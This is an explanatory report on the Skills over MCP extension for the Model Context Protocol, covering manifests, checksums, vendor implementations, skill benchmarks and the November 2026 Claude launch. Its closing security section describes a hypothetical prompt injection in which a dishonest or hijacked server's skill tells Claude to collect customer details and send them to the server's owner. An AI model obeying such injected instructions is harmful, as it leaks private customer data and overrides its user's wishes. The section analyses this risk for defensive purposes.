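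The client lists a server's skills by sending `skills/list`. In the late draft that Arcade describes, the reply has an entry for each skill with its address, the header of its `SKILL.md`, a revision and a manifest. Khadder's *What are Skills over MCP?* includes a sample reply that describes a refunds skill and gives a checksum for every file.

The address of the shop's skill file is `skill://refund-processing/SKILL.md`. A larger company could group its skills, as in Arcade's example `skill://acme/billing/refund/SKILL.md`. The last part before the file name must match the name in the skill's header, so a host can read the skill's name from its address. Some frameworks check this before the server starts. Skybridge, for example, won't build a server if a skill's name and folder don't match. Cloudflare (2026), whose server began offering skills in October, uses the same pattern of name followed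 by path.

The manifest lists the skill's files. For the refund skill it contains the following, with invented sizes and shortened, invented checksums:

| File | Size | SHA-256 checksum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `skill://refund-processing/SKILL.md` | 442 bytes | `7be1…c04f` |
| `skill://refund-processing/references/gift-cards.md` | 1,310 bytes | `a3f8…5e12` |

SHA-256 is a standard calculation that turns a file of any length into a number of 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same number, but changing a single character gives a completely different number.

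The host gives the model the skill's name and description and keeps the manifest. According to Cornelißen, the specification lets clients fetch a skill's files only when they need the skill, not as soon as they connect, so the host can't fetch them yet. Then the member of staff types, "Refund order 10482, the kettle arrived broken." The model asks for the skill because the description lists a customer wanting money back as a reason to use it.

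**Reading the instructions.** The client fetches the file with the message that MCP already had for resources:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "resources/read",
  "params": { "uri": "skill://refund-processing/SKILL.md" }
}
```

The host calculates the checksum of what it receives and compares it with the one in the manifest. If the two match, the host adds the text to the conversation. Yahhi saw this sequence after moving the AimYear skill to its server. Claude Code called `server/discover` and `skills/list`, read `skill://aim/SKILL.md`, checked its SHA-256 and put the text into the chat, and no code ran when the skill was selected.

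Following the skill's instructions, the model calls `find_order`, which shows that the customer bought the kettle twelve days ago for £45 with a gift card. It then calls `check_return` and finds a photo of the damage, which is enough for faulty goods. The price is below £100, so no manager has to approve the refund. Because the customer paid with a gift card, the model requests the second file, which the client fetches and checks in the same way. The model calls `issue_refund` only after that. Without the skill, it would have had the same three tools but no instructions to look for a photo or treat gift cards differently.

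### When one file changes

On Tuesday the shop cuts its time limit from thirty days to fourteen. It edits one line of `SKILL.md` on its server. The next time the host asks for the list, it receives a new manifest:

| File | Size | Checksum on Monday | Checksum on Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `SKILL.md` | 442 bytes | `7be1…c04f` | `2d90…81aa` |
| `references/gift-cards.md` | 1,310 bytes | `a3f8…5e12` | `a3f8…5e12` |

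"30" and "14" have the same number of characters, so the file's size hasn't changed, and a host that compared only sizes would have kept the old rule. A host that compares checksums can tell that `SKILL.md` has changed and that any copy it has of the gift-card file is still current. It can't tell what changed in `SKILL.md`, or whether the change matters, until it fetches the file again.

Cornelißen reports that an approval covers one exact manifest, so any approval the user gave on Monday doesn't cover Tuesday's changed manifest. This is strict, since correcting a spelling mistake invalidates an approval just as rewriting the refund policy does. But it also means that a user who approved a harmless first version of a skill hasn't approved whatever the server sends next.

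How soon the host detects a change depends on how long it may reuse the old list. Yahhi set this limit to five minutes, so every user gets a new version of the AimYear skill within about that time. But if the model read the thirty-day rule in a conversation on Tuesday morning, that text is still in the conversation in the afternoon unless the host loads the skill again.

The shop might also publish its change after the host receives the list but before it reads the file. The host would then have the new file and the old checksum, which don't match, so it should discard the file. It can use `skills/get` to request a fresh entry for this skill, without fetching the whole list again, and then read the file again.

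The checksum protects against mix-ups of this kind and against files altered in transit. It doesn't show that the instructions are good, because the same server supplies both the file and the manifest.

### Skills for one user, and limits on size

A server that knows who is calling can offer different skills to different people. The shop could give its managers a skill for approving large refunds and leave it out of everyone else's list. Similarly, the server in olaservo's demonstration for GitHub could switch a skill on or off depending on, for instance, which groups of tools were active, and could serve skills that belonged to a particular code repository.

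Checksums work normally in these cases because each skill is still a fixed file. A server can't provide a checksum in advance if it writes the text only when someone requests it, perhaps to include the customer's current plan. According to Arcade, the August draft let a server mark such a file as dynamic instead of giving a checksum. The host then can't use the list to verify the file or detect changes to it. A server can avoid this by writing the personal version and calculating its checksum before answering `skills/list`.

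Personal skills also require the user to sign in, which may interfere with discovery. Yahhi found that AimYear's server had refused every `server/discover` request for most of November because it required a sign-in first, and concluded that finding and reading skills had to work without one. That suits a skill that is the same for everybody, but it wouldn't suit the shop's list for managers.

The draft that Arcade read at the end of August limited a skill to 512 files and 16 MB. These are draft figures, and a host may set lower limits. Because the manifest lists the size of each file, a host can add up the sizes and reject an oversized skill before downloading anything.

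### What twenty skills cost

Suppose that a user has connected several servers which together offer twenty skills. The model reads them in the same stages as any other skill in the Agent Skills format. At about 100 tokens for a description and 5,000 for the longest recommended `SKILL.md`, the cost is:

| What the model has read | Descriptions | Instructions | Total tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
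| Descriptions only | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| One skill loaded | 2,000 | 1 × 5,000 = 5,000 | 7,000 |
| All twenty loaded | 2,000 | 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 | 102,000 |

Loading one skill instead of all twenty saves 95,000 tokens, or about 93 per cent. Supporting files would come on top in each case.

These figures are for skills of the maximum length, where staged loading saves the most. At roughly four characters to a token, the refund skill's instructions come to about 110 tokens, hardly more than the allowance for a description. Twenty skills of that size would take up around 2,000 tokens as descriptions and a little over 4,000 with everything loaded. For a server with a few short rules, the old server instructions would have kept token use nearly as low. With a skill, though, the shop can add a long section on recalls or customs duties without making every conversation longer.

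Skill descriptions can also use many tokens. Arcade suggests that a documentation server could offer thousands of skills, with a description of each in the model's context. Two thousand descriptions would take up 200,000 tokens before the user typed anything. The host would need a way to search them, as Claude Code already does with tools, or the server would have to list fewer skills.

The manifest should use none of the model's context, provided the host keeps it out of the conversation. Otherwise, if the twenty skills had five files each, their checksums alone would add 6,400 characters of meaningless digits.

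### Plugin packages

Agent Plugins 1.0.0, another way of bundling skills with servers, was announced on 6 August 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's release. It is a package format that doesn't belong to any one AI company. According to Arcade, each package contains a `plugin.json` file that describes the package, a folder of skills, and an `mcp.json` file that lists the MCP servers to connect. The format doesn't specify how people get and install the packages.

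Both approaches spare the user from finding a server and its skill separately. A plugin puts a copy of the skill on the user's side, and that copy doesn't change until someone installs a new version, so it can go out of date just as Yahhi's hand-copied skill did. With Skills over MCP, the shop keeps the skill on its server and each host fetches it from there, so a connected host that follows the extension can pick up a change without a reinstall.

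But because a plugin's copy of a skill doesn't change, a company can have its security staff read the plugin once and then give that exact version to everyone. The skill's text remains available even when the server is down. Plugins also suit work that involves several services. If the shop keeps its orders in one system and its accounts in another, a plugin can connect both servers and include a skill for using them together. An April version of the working group's Model Context Protocol project page listed such skills among the needs the group wanted to meet. A skill on the order server can mention the accounting tools, but the order server can't ensure that the user has connected them.

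The working group left packaging out of its scope. According to its charter, people had asked for installable bundles of skills, servers and settings, but those belong to a broader effort. As Arcade points out, developers can also put a server that supplies its own skills inside a plugin. The plugin then handles installation, while the instructions still come from the server.

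## Early adopters and the evidence that skills help, August to November 2026

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI started accepting skills from MCP servers in its plugins, according to Arcade. A plugin is a package that adds tools, skills or both to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Skills over MCP was still a draft, and OpenAI built only part of it. OpenAI copied a server's skills when the developer submitted the plugin, and ChatGPT and Codex did not fetch newer versions from the server.

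### How OpenAI imports skills

To publish its refund skill this way, the shop's developer would press a button labelled "Scan Tools" on OpenAI's submission page. OpenAI then asked the server for its skills, fetched every file and compared each one with its checksum, according to OpenAI's *Plugins*, the company's documentation for developers as it stood in late August. It also checked that the header of each `SKILL.md` matched the one in the server's list. The copies went into a draft of the plugin, within these limits:

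| What OpenAI limited | Maximum |
| --- | --- |
| Skills imported from the server | 5 |
| Files in one skill | 100 |
| Size of `SKILL.md` | 256 KiB |
| Size of each supporting file | 1 MiB |
| Total size of one skill | 5 MiB |
| ZIP archives of all the skills in one scan | 8 MiB |

A KiB is 1,024 bytes and a MiB is about 5 per cent more than a megabyte. Five skills of the maximum size would total 25 MiB and would have to shrink to less than a third of that when zipped. If any skill broke a limit or failed a check, OpenAI still listed the server's tools but did not update any of the draft's imported skills, even if the other skills were valid.

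The draft standard allowed 512 files and 16 MB per skill, and Arcade pointed out that developers who wanted their skills to work everywhere had to stay within both sets of limits. The size limits hardly matter for written instructions, because 256 KiB is about 65,000 tokens at four characters to a token, thirteen times the recommended maximum for a `SKILL.md`. The limit of five skills is much tighter for a large service, as the demonstration built on GitHub's server had 28 skills.

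These limits may no longer apply. In August, OpenAI's *Submit plugins* let developers either upload their skills in a ZIP file or import them from a server. In late October, *Build skills* still described the import and called the result a snapshot. By mid-November, *Upload and submit your plugin* had developers upload a ZIP file and included no step for importing from a server. OpenAI may have dropped the import or just left it out of the new instructions, but its users still get a copy of the skills either way.

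The November procedure has different rules for updating tools and skills. OpenAI scans a published plugin's server every day, and changes to the tools go live once they pass automated checks. A change to a skill requires a new ZIP file and a new version of the plugin, so a skill can become outdated when the tools change. If the shop replaced `check_return` with a tool of another name, the old tool would disappear after the next scan, but the skill would still contain instructions to call it.

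### Live and copied skills compared

Microsoft had taken the other approach a month earlier. Its *Discover Agent Skills from MCP servers in .NET* (2026) introduced experimental support for reading skills live in agents built with its .NET software. In Microsoft's example, a company has a finance assistant, a helper for on-call engineers and a data-governance agent that all use the same server. When the company changes its expense policy there, each agent gets the new text the next time it looks for skills.

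If the refund shop cut its time limit from thirty days to fourteen, a host that reads skills live would pick up the change at its next check. ChatGPT would keep using the old rule until the shop submitted a new version, OpenAI approved it and the shop published it. In the meantime, the model might promise a refund on day twenty. The shop can limit the damage by having `issue_refund` check the date, since changes to a tool on the shop's own server take effect immediately.

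The delay also gives people time to catch mistakes. If somebody at the shop types "140 days" instead of "14", a live skill spreads the error as fast as a correction. A copied skill goes through review first, which also matters for security. For a plugin with an MCP server, OpenAI asks for five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. Reviewers can run these on the exact text that users will receive. A live skill can change after it is tested, so the test is weak evidence about the instructions users will receive later.

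Copying also rules out most tailoring. OpenAI takes one copy for everybody, so the shop can't show its skill for approving large refunds only to managers. A server also couldn't submit instructions that it generates for each user, because OpenAI's importer required a checksum for every file. The working group considered tailoring one of the main reasons to serve skills over MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Skills Over MCP Interest Group* lists access by role, separate content for each customer and instructions matched to a product's version. A developer can partly tailor a copied skill by telling the model to call a tool that returns the current user's rules.

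A copied skill remains available when the server goes down completely, but it doesn't help much. The model can still explain the refund policy, but it can't look up an order or pay anyone, because the tools for that are on the same server.

A partial failure is worse for live skills, because if the server can't deliver its skills but its tools still work, the model can issue refunds without the rules for doing so. This could happen in fast-agent, a program for running AI agents. *Add Skills-over-MCP SEP support to host* (olaservo, 2026) added live skills to the program, which logged a failed search for skills and started the agent anyway. A host can reduce the risk by saving the last copy it verified. Arcade reports that fast-agent had begun to do this by August and refused any file that didn't match its checksum.

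### Other early implementations

The April version of fast-agent put skills from servers and skills from the user's own disk into one list, and the model opened both kinds with the same tool. When two skills had the same name, fast-agent kept the one on disk. This is one answer to a problem Jones raised in June. The payments company Stripe might supply a general skill called `refund-processing`, and a shop that uses Stripe might have its own skill of that name, covering who may approve a refund. Under fast-agent's rule, the model would see the shop's policy, which is probably what the shop wants, but not Stripe's advice on using its tools.

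Arcade counts GitHub's server, fast-agent and the testing tool MCPJam among the early adopters. The published work on GitHub's server consists of trial versions. *The Skill Dealer*, a post by one of the server's developers, describes a proposed change that replaces the server instructions with 27 skills for jobs such as reviewing a pull request or finding out why an automated build failed. An automatic test checks that each tool is covered by at least one skill, so anyone who adds a tool must decide what job it belongs to.

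olaservo's demonstration could also read skills stored in any repository on GitHub. In a trial on Anthropic's public collection, it found 18 skills and fetched both the main file and a supporting file of the PDF skill. That shows the delivery works, including for skills that the server's own developers didn't write. olaservo did not intend the demonstration for merging into GitHub's server as it stood.

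Several of these projects also followed a draft that has since changed. Microsoft's package and the April version of fast-agent looked for skills in an index file, which `skills/list` later replaced, so both would need an update to work with servers that follow only the final standard. olaservo's demonstration server listed its skills in the same kind of file and would need an update to work with clients that follow only the final standard.

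The official record of support, Model Context Protocol's *Client matrix*, lists clients by the extensions they support. It covers applications for end users, developer tools, programming frameworks, and gateways that companies put between clients and servers. Volunteers maintain the matrix by submitting corrections, so an entry is a contributor's report of support and may not mean that the client has passed the working group's tests. The group's charter sets three measures of success and marks only the first, a published specification, as achieved. The other two are implementations that pass the tests and independent clients and servers that load skills consistently.

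### Whether models read the skills they are offered

Even when the host fully supports skills, a skill does nothing until the model opens it. Jones reported that in the working group's early experiments, models often ignored the skills and went straight to the tools. Some failed with the tools first and only then found the skill. A server instruction to read the skill first made this less common, but models followed it less reliably as the context grew. Jones gives no number of runs, list of models or success rates, so her account supports the direction of these effects but not their size.

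The design of one such test is public. In April olaservo had an agent review a real pull request on GitHub with a skill for the same three-step procedure as in the test of server instructions on the protocol's blog. A run passed only if it met all five conditions:

1. The model opened the skill before it used any tool that changes a pull request.
2. It created a draft review without submitting it.
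3. It then added at least one comment to the draft.
4. It submitted the review with a verdict, such as approval or a request for changes.
5. It never created and submitted a review in a single call.

olaservo also removed hints that could have helped the model. An earlier version had given the agent an instruction that mentioned GitHub pull request workflows, which might have pointed it towards the skill. The test also switched off the server instructions. olaservo planned to run the same scenario in Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the coding agent Goose, but the published description contains no pass rates.

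The first condition is the most informative. In the blog's test, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the procedure every time without any instruction, so a model like it could meet the last four conditions without having learned anything from the skill. GPT-5-Mini usually got the sequence wrong on its own, so it had much more room to improve.

*The Skill Dealer* suggests that the model skips skills because it has to decide whether to open one before seeing its contents, so it sometimes decides wrongly or too late. The tools, by contrast, are usually already in its context with full descriptions. Telling the model to read the skill first helps, but it brings back some of the server instructions that skills were meant to replace.

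The same post describes a stricter remedy, in which each skill names the tools it needs and the host hides them until the model opens the skill. In the refund shop, the model would not see `issue_refund` until it had opened `refund-processing`, so it could hardly skip the rules. But a model that fails to recognise the right skill would then lack the tool as well. The method also requires the host to understand a label in the skill's header that is not part of the standard. The developer had not yet measured whether the method saved tokens, and left for future work whether the skills improved the reviews.

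### Benchmarks of skills

The evidence is much better on what skills do once an agent has the right ones installed. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents on the same tasks with and without skills that people selected for those tasks. Its current version covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and settings, with models from eleven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Skills raised the average score by 16.6 percentage points, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

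Skills help on average, but they make performance worse on some tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports results from an earlier version of the benchmark with seven combinations and 7,308 recorded runs. Performance fell on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. The model already did these tasks well, and the skill gave it conflicting guidance. More tasks may fall into this group as models improve, so a skill that helps today's model could hinder the next one. OpenAI now tells developers to check for conflicting instructions when they write or import skills for its model GPT-6 Astra.

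Length mattered as well. In the same version, skills with moderately detailed guidance raised scores by 18.8 points, while those meant to document everything lowered them by 2.9. On this evidence, pasting the whole manual into `SKILL.md` would be a bad choice for a company that runs an MCP server, though an easy one. Skills written by models gave no consistent benefit, according to O'Reilly's *Agent skills work*, an overview of four papers from 2026.

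Skills can partly make up for a weaker model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, completed 27.7 per cent of the tasks with skills, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 completed 22.0 per cent without them. A company might therefore save money by pairing a cheap model with good instructions. But both models failed most of the tasks, and both date from 2025.

The main weakness of these results is that somebody had already found the right skill for each task, whereas real users have a mixed collection from which the agent has to choose. The Decoder's *Agent skills look great in benchmarks but fall apart under realistic conditions* describes a study that used 34,000 skills from real-world collections. Under realistic conditions, the skills barely helped, and weaker models did worse with them than without. This is consistent with SkillsBench, since even a library containing very helpful skills can be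 useless if the agent picks badly from it.

Two projects from November 2026 try to measure directly how well agents choose skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) will run each task with no skill, with a skill that an expert chose, and with a library from which the agent has to choose. The difference between the last two results would show how much poor selection lowers performance. It will also test agents with and without memories of earlier work, in four agent programs. The tasks come from researchers in materials science and biology. So far the project has published its design but no results.

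*Skill-Venus* (2026) has 250 tasks on which an agent must both search for skills and use them. A task was included only if at least one agent did better with the full set of skills than it did with none, and better than it did with any single skill missing. For example, a task with one skill for refunds and another for customs duties would qualify only if removing either skill lowered the same agent's score. This is a sensible way to compare search methods, since finding the right skills affects the score. But it can't show how often skills help in general, because it leaves out the tasks on which they don't.

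A test by Arize, which sells software for evaluating AI systems, shows that a skill's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. *MCP vs CLI skills for agents* compared MCP tools with skills for GitHub's command-line program. On a request to create a branch and open a pull request, the agent with MCP tools needed 8 calls, 33 seconds and about 16 cents on average. With one of the command-line skills, it needed 22 calls, nearly a minute and a half, and 50 cents. Over the whole set of tasks, however, Arize concluded that skills did better overall, and it was ready to publish before it added runs without any skill and had to redo much of the analysis. GitHub's command-line program appears on thousands of web pages, so a model may know how to use it without instructions. A skill containing the refund shop's rules has more to add, because those rules are private and don't appear on those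 pages.

### Installed skills and served skills

These benchmarks test installed skills or an agent's search through a library, not skills that a server supplies alongside its tools. With a served skill, the host has to support the extension and fetch the files. The model then has to open the skill even though it could call the tools straight away, and the working group saw models fail at this step. If models read served skills half as often as they read those in SkillsBench, and benefited as much each time, the average gain would fall from 16.6 points to about 8.

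Skills supplied by a server could also help more, because the server's developers know its tools and can write the skills to match them, and because the user has fewer unrelated skills to choose from than in a library of thousands. The working group's experiments come closest to testing this, but the accounts by Jones and olaservo contain no success rates. A proper test would connect the same model to the same server with the server's skills on and off, and record how often the model opened a skill and how often it finished the job correctly.

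## The launch of 24 November 2026 and how the features behave in Claude

The release of 24 November 2026, two years after the launch of MCP, brought server-supplied skills to ordinary users of Claude and Claude Code. Skills over MCP is still in beta, while tasks and elicitation are generally available. Anthropic also announced a fourth feature, File Uploads, which was not yet ready. The table combines Anthropic's announcement with the plans that Cornelißen listed on 26 November.

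| Feature | Status | Pro, Max and Ultra | Team | Enterprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skills over MCP | Public beta | On by default | Available once an admin enables it | "Coming soon" |
| Tasks | Generally available | Available | Rolling out | Rolling out |
| Elicitation | Generally available | Available | Rolling out | Rolling out |
| File Uploads | Announced | Planned | Planned for eligible customers | Planned for eligible customers |

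Pro, Max and Ultra are plans for individuals, and Team and Enterprise are for organisations. If the refund shop has a Team plan and its admin hasn't enabled the beta, the staff get the server's tools without its refund skill. On an Enterprise plan, the admin can't enable the beta yet.

During the rollout, only some of a server's users will have access to tasks, so the shop's server has to be able to run `export_orders` either as a task or as an ordinary call.

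### What the first services do with the features

Anthropic named three companies whose servers already supplied skills. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, uses them to help Claude design and update a whole shop. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, uses them to introduce new customers to its service and set them up in Claude. Skills from Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, help Claude draw on an organisation's information when it analyses work. Carta, which keeps records of who owns shares in private companies, plans a skill for drafting and issuing equity from an uploaded document.

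Shopify's use is closest to the refund shop's, since redesigning a shop takes many tool calls in a sensible order. HubSpot's skill seems to be as much for the user as for the model, because a new customer may not know what to ask for. Anthropic describes each company's use in one sentence and gives no figures on how often Claude opens the skills or whether they improve its work.

Supabase, which had been waiting for a way to ask questions without keeping sessions, now uses elicitation to have the user confirm the cost before it creates a paid project. It also asks before it runs a database command that would destroy data. Railway, a hosting company, asks before deleting a service. According to Cornelißen, GitHub makes the user type a repository's name before it deletes the repository.

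A host could ask for approval before any of these calls, but it might not have information about what the project costs or what the command would delete. The server has this information, so it can include it in the question. GitHub's method also makes users more likely to notice if the model has picked `shop-website` instead of `shop-website-old`, because they have to type the name, whereas a user in a hurry might just click "yes". The check covers only deletions made through the MCP server, so it wouldn't run if Claude Code deleted the repository with GitHub's command-line program.

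Cornelißen and 凤凰网 both name companies that use skills and elicitation, but neither names one that uses tasks. The Amazon cases behind the original proposal for tasks show that some companies wanted background jobs, but they don't show that anyone is running them in Claude.

### Sending a file without reading it

File Uploads will let Claude send PDFs, spreadsheets and images to a server without passing them through the model's context window, according to 凤凰网. At present, the model writes the inputs to a tool. If the shop's staff upload a list of 400 customers who bought the recalled kettle, the model may have to read the list and then write it all out again as the input to `refund_batch`. At 60 characters per customer, the list is about 6,000 tokens, so reading and copying it takes about 12,000. The model could also refund the wrong person if it miscopies one digit of an order number.

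Copying is impractical for a PDF or a photograph. Base64, an encoding that turns such a file into text, uses four characters for every three bytes. A one-megabyte PDF becomes about 1.3 million characters, or roughly 330,000 tokens at four characters to a token. The model would have to reproduce all of them without error.

With a direct upload, the model should only have to choose the file and the tool, while the host sends the contents. This saves nothing if Claude has to read the file anyway, for example to check the customer list for duplicates. It helps most when the server reads the file instead, as Carta's server might with a document that sets out a share grant.

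Claude Code already does something similar with large results from a server. According to Anthropic's documentation, it saves a text result of more than 25,000 tokens to a file by default and gives Claude the location. Claude can then open the file when it needs the contents.

### Skills in Claude Code

Sources differ on which version of Claude Code first supported server-supplied skills. Cornelißen, who cites Anthropic's documentation, gives 2.1.331 as the minimum. An unofficial list of releases, oaoage's *Claude Code の版ごとに変わったこと（日本語）*, dates that version to 23 November but lists the beta under 2.1.332, published on 25 November. Version 2.1.332 or later is recent enough by either account.

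Claude Code puts the server's name before each skill's name, in the form `<server>:<skill>`. If the shop's server is called `kettleshop`, its refund-processing skill becomes `kettleshop:refund-processing`. Claude can load the skill when it is relevant to a request, and the permission settings determine whether Claude asks first. The user can also start the skill by typing a slash and its name.

Claude Code puts the server's name before the skill's name to distinguish skills from different sources. If Stripe's server also offered `refund-processing`, Claude Code would list `stripe:refund-processing` beside the shop's own skill, and Claude would have to choose the right one. By contrast, fast-agent dropped a server's skill if one on disk had the same name.

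Skills from connectors and from servers inside plugins get an extra prefix, as in `claude_ai_Docs:pdf`, so the same skill can have different names for two users who connected the server differently. This may become more common, because Claude Code's release of 3 December lets users on paid plans add a remote server as a Claude connector from the terminal, according to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.335* (2026). Developers who tell users to type a command should probably give it with and without the extra prefix.

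Claude Code accepts up to 100 skills from each server, with a maximum of 100 KB per text file and 400 KB per skill, according to the documentation Yahhi quotes. A server could therefore supply as many skills as the GitHub demonstration had, but not a skill with two megabytes of templates, which OpenAI's August import could take.

A text file of 100 KB is about 25,000 tokens, five times the recommended maximum for `SKILL.md`. The descriptions of 100 skills would add about 10,000 tokens before Claude opened any of them.

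### Why a skill may not appear

Cornelißen reports that the documentation lists an outdated server as a common cause of missing skills. Skills require the protocol version of 28 July 2026, but a server on an older version can still provide all its tools, so the user sees a working connection and no skills.

Claude Code also has to detect that the server supports the new version. It normally checks when it connects. For a server that runs on the user's own machine, it may skip the check for seven days, for instance if the server shut down the last time Claude Code checked. A developer who upgrades such a server and sees no change can set `MCP_PROTOCOL_NEGOTIATION` to `auto`, which makes Claude Code check sooner. Anthropic can also keep a particular server on the older protocol through a remote setting that the server's developer can't change.

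Claude Code loads connectors from a Claude account, along with their skills, only when the user signs in with a Claude subscription. They don't load when the user works with an API key. A user whose skills are missing can start by running `/mcp` to see which servers Claude Code has connected to.

### Slow calls and tasks in Claude Code

Claude Code could probably keep working during some slow tool calls before the November release, although 凤凰网 reported that Claude had to wait for every call. A version of Anthropic's documentation that still lists tasks as a public beta, and so probably predates the launch, describes two ways to do this. Claude Code moves an ordinary call to the background if it is still running after two minutes. If the server supports tasks, Claude can continue as soon as the server accepts the job. Tasks required Claude Code version 2.1.304 or later.

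The two methods look similar to the user but handle problems differently:

| What happens | Ordinary call in the background | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A remote server sends nothing for five minutes | Claude Code ends the call with an error | Claude Code keeps checking the status |
| The user exits Claude Code | The background call ends | A remote server keeps working, and the user can resume the session to follow the job |

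Suppose `refund_batch` takes twenty minutes and sends no progress reports. As an ordinary call, it moves to the background after two minutes and fails after five. The server may still be refunding customers at that point, so repeating the call could refund them twice. As a task, the job has no time limit in Claude Code by default. However, the usual limits apply until Claude Code receives the task handle, so the server must accept the job promptly. The shop's developer should have the tool create the task before contacting the bank.

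A task reliably outlasts the session only if its server is remote. A server on the user's machine stops when Claude Code exits, although the task list still labels its tasks as surviving. In the earlier example, the accountant's export would survive a laptop restart if it ran on the shop's computers, but probably not if the server ran on the laptop.

When a task finishes, a line appears in the transcript and Claude receives the result. If Claude is idle, it starts working on the result without waiting for a new message. If it is busy, the user can ask for the result later. The user can also stop a task from the `/tasks` list. Claude Code then asks the server to cancel the task and permanently stops tracking it.

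If a task needs an answer from the user, Claude Code opens a dialog. The dialog stays hidden while the task list is open, so a user checking the list to see why a job has stalled has to close it to see the question. Since version 2.1.324, the user can press Esc to answer later. In an unattended session, Claude Code asks the server to cancel any task that has a question. An overnight run of the accountant's export would therefore end when the server found the phone numbers. Developers of unattended jobs need to get such decisions before the job starts.

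The same documentation gives a username and password prompt as an example of a form. MCP's rules forbid this, so developers should use a link instead. Claude Code supports only forms, not links, for connectors on older versions of the protocol, so a service that needs the user to sign in or pay on its website midway through a job has another reason to upgrade.

### One developer's move to served skills

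Yahhi moved two servers to Skills over MCP in two days, using Claude Code to write the code. The servers were AimYear, the goal tracker whose skill had gone out of date on Yahhi's own machine, and worklore, a site where developers publish accounts of their work. Both already had working tools, but neither supported the July version of the protocol.

AimYear used version 1 of MCP's TypeScript library, which can't handle the July protocol. Yahhi added version 2 at the same web address and sent it only the requests that used the new protocol, so older clients kept working. For worklore, which is written in Python, Yahhi implemented the new messages without the library.

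Yahhi then found that other programs had been checking for the new protocol for weeks. Between 1 and 26 November, each server received about 2,000 `server/discover` requests and rejected them all, AimYear because it required a sign-in and worklore because it didn't recognise the message. Most of the requests came from directories and automated collectors, one of which sent more than 800 to each server, so the total is a poor measure of how many people wanted the skills. The rest came from real clients, including OpenAI's and, from 16 November, Claude Code.

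Yahhi fixed the refusals by letting anyone discover the servers and read their skills while still requiring sign-in for tool calls. A stranger can now read AimYear's instructions but can't use its tools to access anyone's goals. Seven minutes after the update, Yahhi's copy of Claude Code requested AimYear's skills and received the new one.

Once a server answered the discovery request, Claude Code sent all its calls to that server through the new protocol, not only those for skills. This included calls to tools that had worked for months, so an error in the new code could have broken the whole service for Claude Code users. Yahhi gave the Python server a switch that turns off the new protocol without another update.

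After the move, Claude Code listed both `/aim`, the old local copy, and `/aimyear:aim`, the one from the server. Yahhi deleted the local copy. Other users who had installed the skill by hand would have to do the same, because publishing it on a server doesn't remove local copies. Until they did, they would have two commands with nearly the same description.

This is one developer's experience with two small services, and Yahhi didn't test whether Claude used the tools better afterwards. The skill was already written, so most of the work went into the protocol upgrade. A company whose server already uses the July version would avoid much of that work, while one with many older clients might need far longer than two days.

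### Anthropic's adoption figures

Developers now download MCP's programming libraries more than 700 million times a month, up from about 90 million a year earlier, according to Anthropic figures reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*. Anthropic also counts more than 10,000 connectors for Claude.

Download counts don't measure users, because many software projects fetch their libraries again every time an automated system builds or tests them. A project that does this fifty times a day adds 1,500 downloads a month, even if nobody uses the product. The libraries also serve every company that supports MCP, so the figure isn't specific to Claude. It includes old versions of the libraries too, so it doesn't show how many developers use the new features. Until late November, for example, AimYear ran on a library that couldn't serve skills.

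The number of connectors is closer to what a Claude user can choose from, but it doesn't measure how many people use each one. It also isn't directly comparable to the 10,000 public MCP servers Anthropic reported in December 2025, because a public server isn't necessarily a Claude connector. The number of connectors that supply at least one skill would be more useful for the November launch. Anthropic's announcement names three, with Carta to follow.

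## Who controls the instructions Claude follows

Two days after the launch, Cornelißen raised the concern that when a skill comes from an outside company's server, that company helps steer Claude and can change the skill's text each time it updates the server. A user who connects the refund shop's server agrees to let Claude use its tools, but may not want Claude to follow instructions that the shop has yet to write. Cornelißen describes this as a risk and does not report any attacks.

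Long before skills, MCP servers supplied Claude with tool descriptions, tool results and server instructions. Any of these can contain a prompt injection, which is text from an outside source that gets a model to follow instructions its user did not give. For most outside text, the defence is simple in principle, because Claude should treat a web page or an order record as information and ignore any commands in it. That defence doesn't work for skills, which are meant to give Claude instructions, so Claude has to judge which of those instructions to follow and how far.

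### Dishonest servers, hijacked servers and conflicting rules

Suppose the shop also connects a discount-code service whose owner wants the shop's customer list. MCP keeps servers apart, so the service can't query the shop's orders itself. But Claude uses both servers in one conversation, and the owner could supply a skill with instructions to look up recent customers and send their details to the service. The customer data then stays private only if Claude refuses or something else blocks the call. The surest protection is not to connect such a server. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory, but it also lets Claude Code users add servers from anywhere and leaves them to decide which to trust.

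A user who carefully chose an honest company's server, and has used it for months without trouble, is still at risk if an attacker takes it over. Because Yahhi has a five-minute limit on old copies, a harmful version would reach every user as quickly as a correction does. The attacker could do damage through the server's tools alone, but a skill would also let them influence what Claude does with everything else in the conversation.

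A skill can also cause trouble without anyone meaning harm. The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above £100, while a payments company's skill might recommend refunding at once to avoid a dispute with the customer's bank. Both rules are reasonable, and a security check of the skill would find nothing wrong. But if Claude follows the skill for a refund above £100, the shop breaks its own policy. This is probably the most common of these problems, since it doesn't require an attacker.

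### What the standard asks of hosts

The security rules in SEP-2640, as Arcade describes them, address each of these cases to some extent. Hosts must treat a skill's text as untrusted and get the user's approval for each skill before running its code. The user's policies take precedence over a skill's instructions, and hosts should show which server supplied a skill. An early draft from March by pja-ant (2026) also recommended that hosts let users read a skill before loading it and switch off individual skills.

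The rule about code exists because a skill can include scripts. If a host ran them automatically, anyone who controlled the server could run programs on the user's computer. The rule offers limited protection, because even a skill without scripts can contain a sentence telling Claude to run a command, and Claude Code already has a tool for that. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a software security nonprofit, warns that skills operate with all the privileges of the agent that reads them. No code ran when Yahhi selected the AimYear skill. Whether any runs later depends on the skill's instructions and what the host allows.

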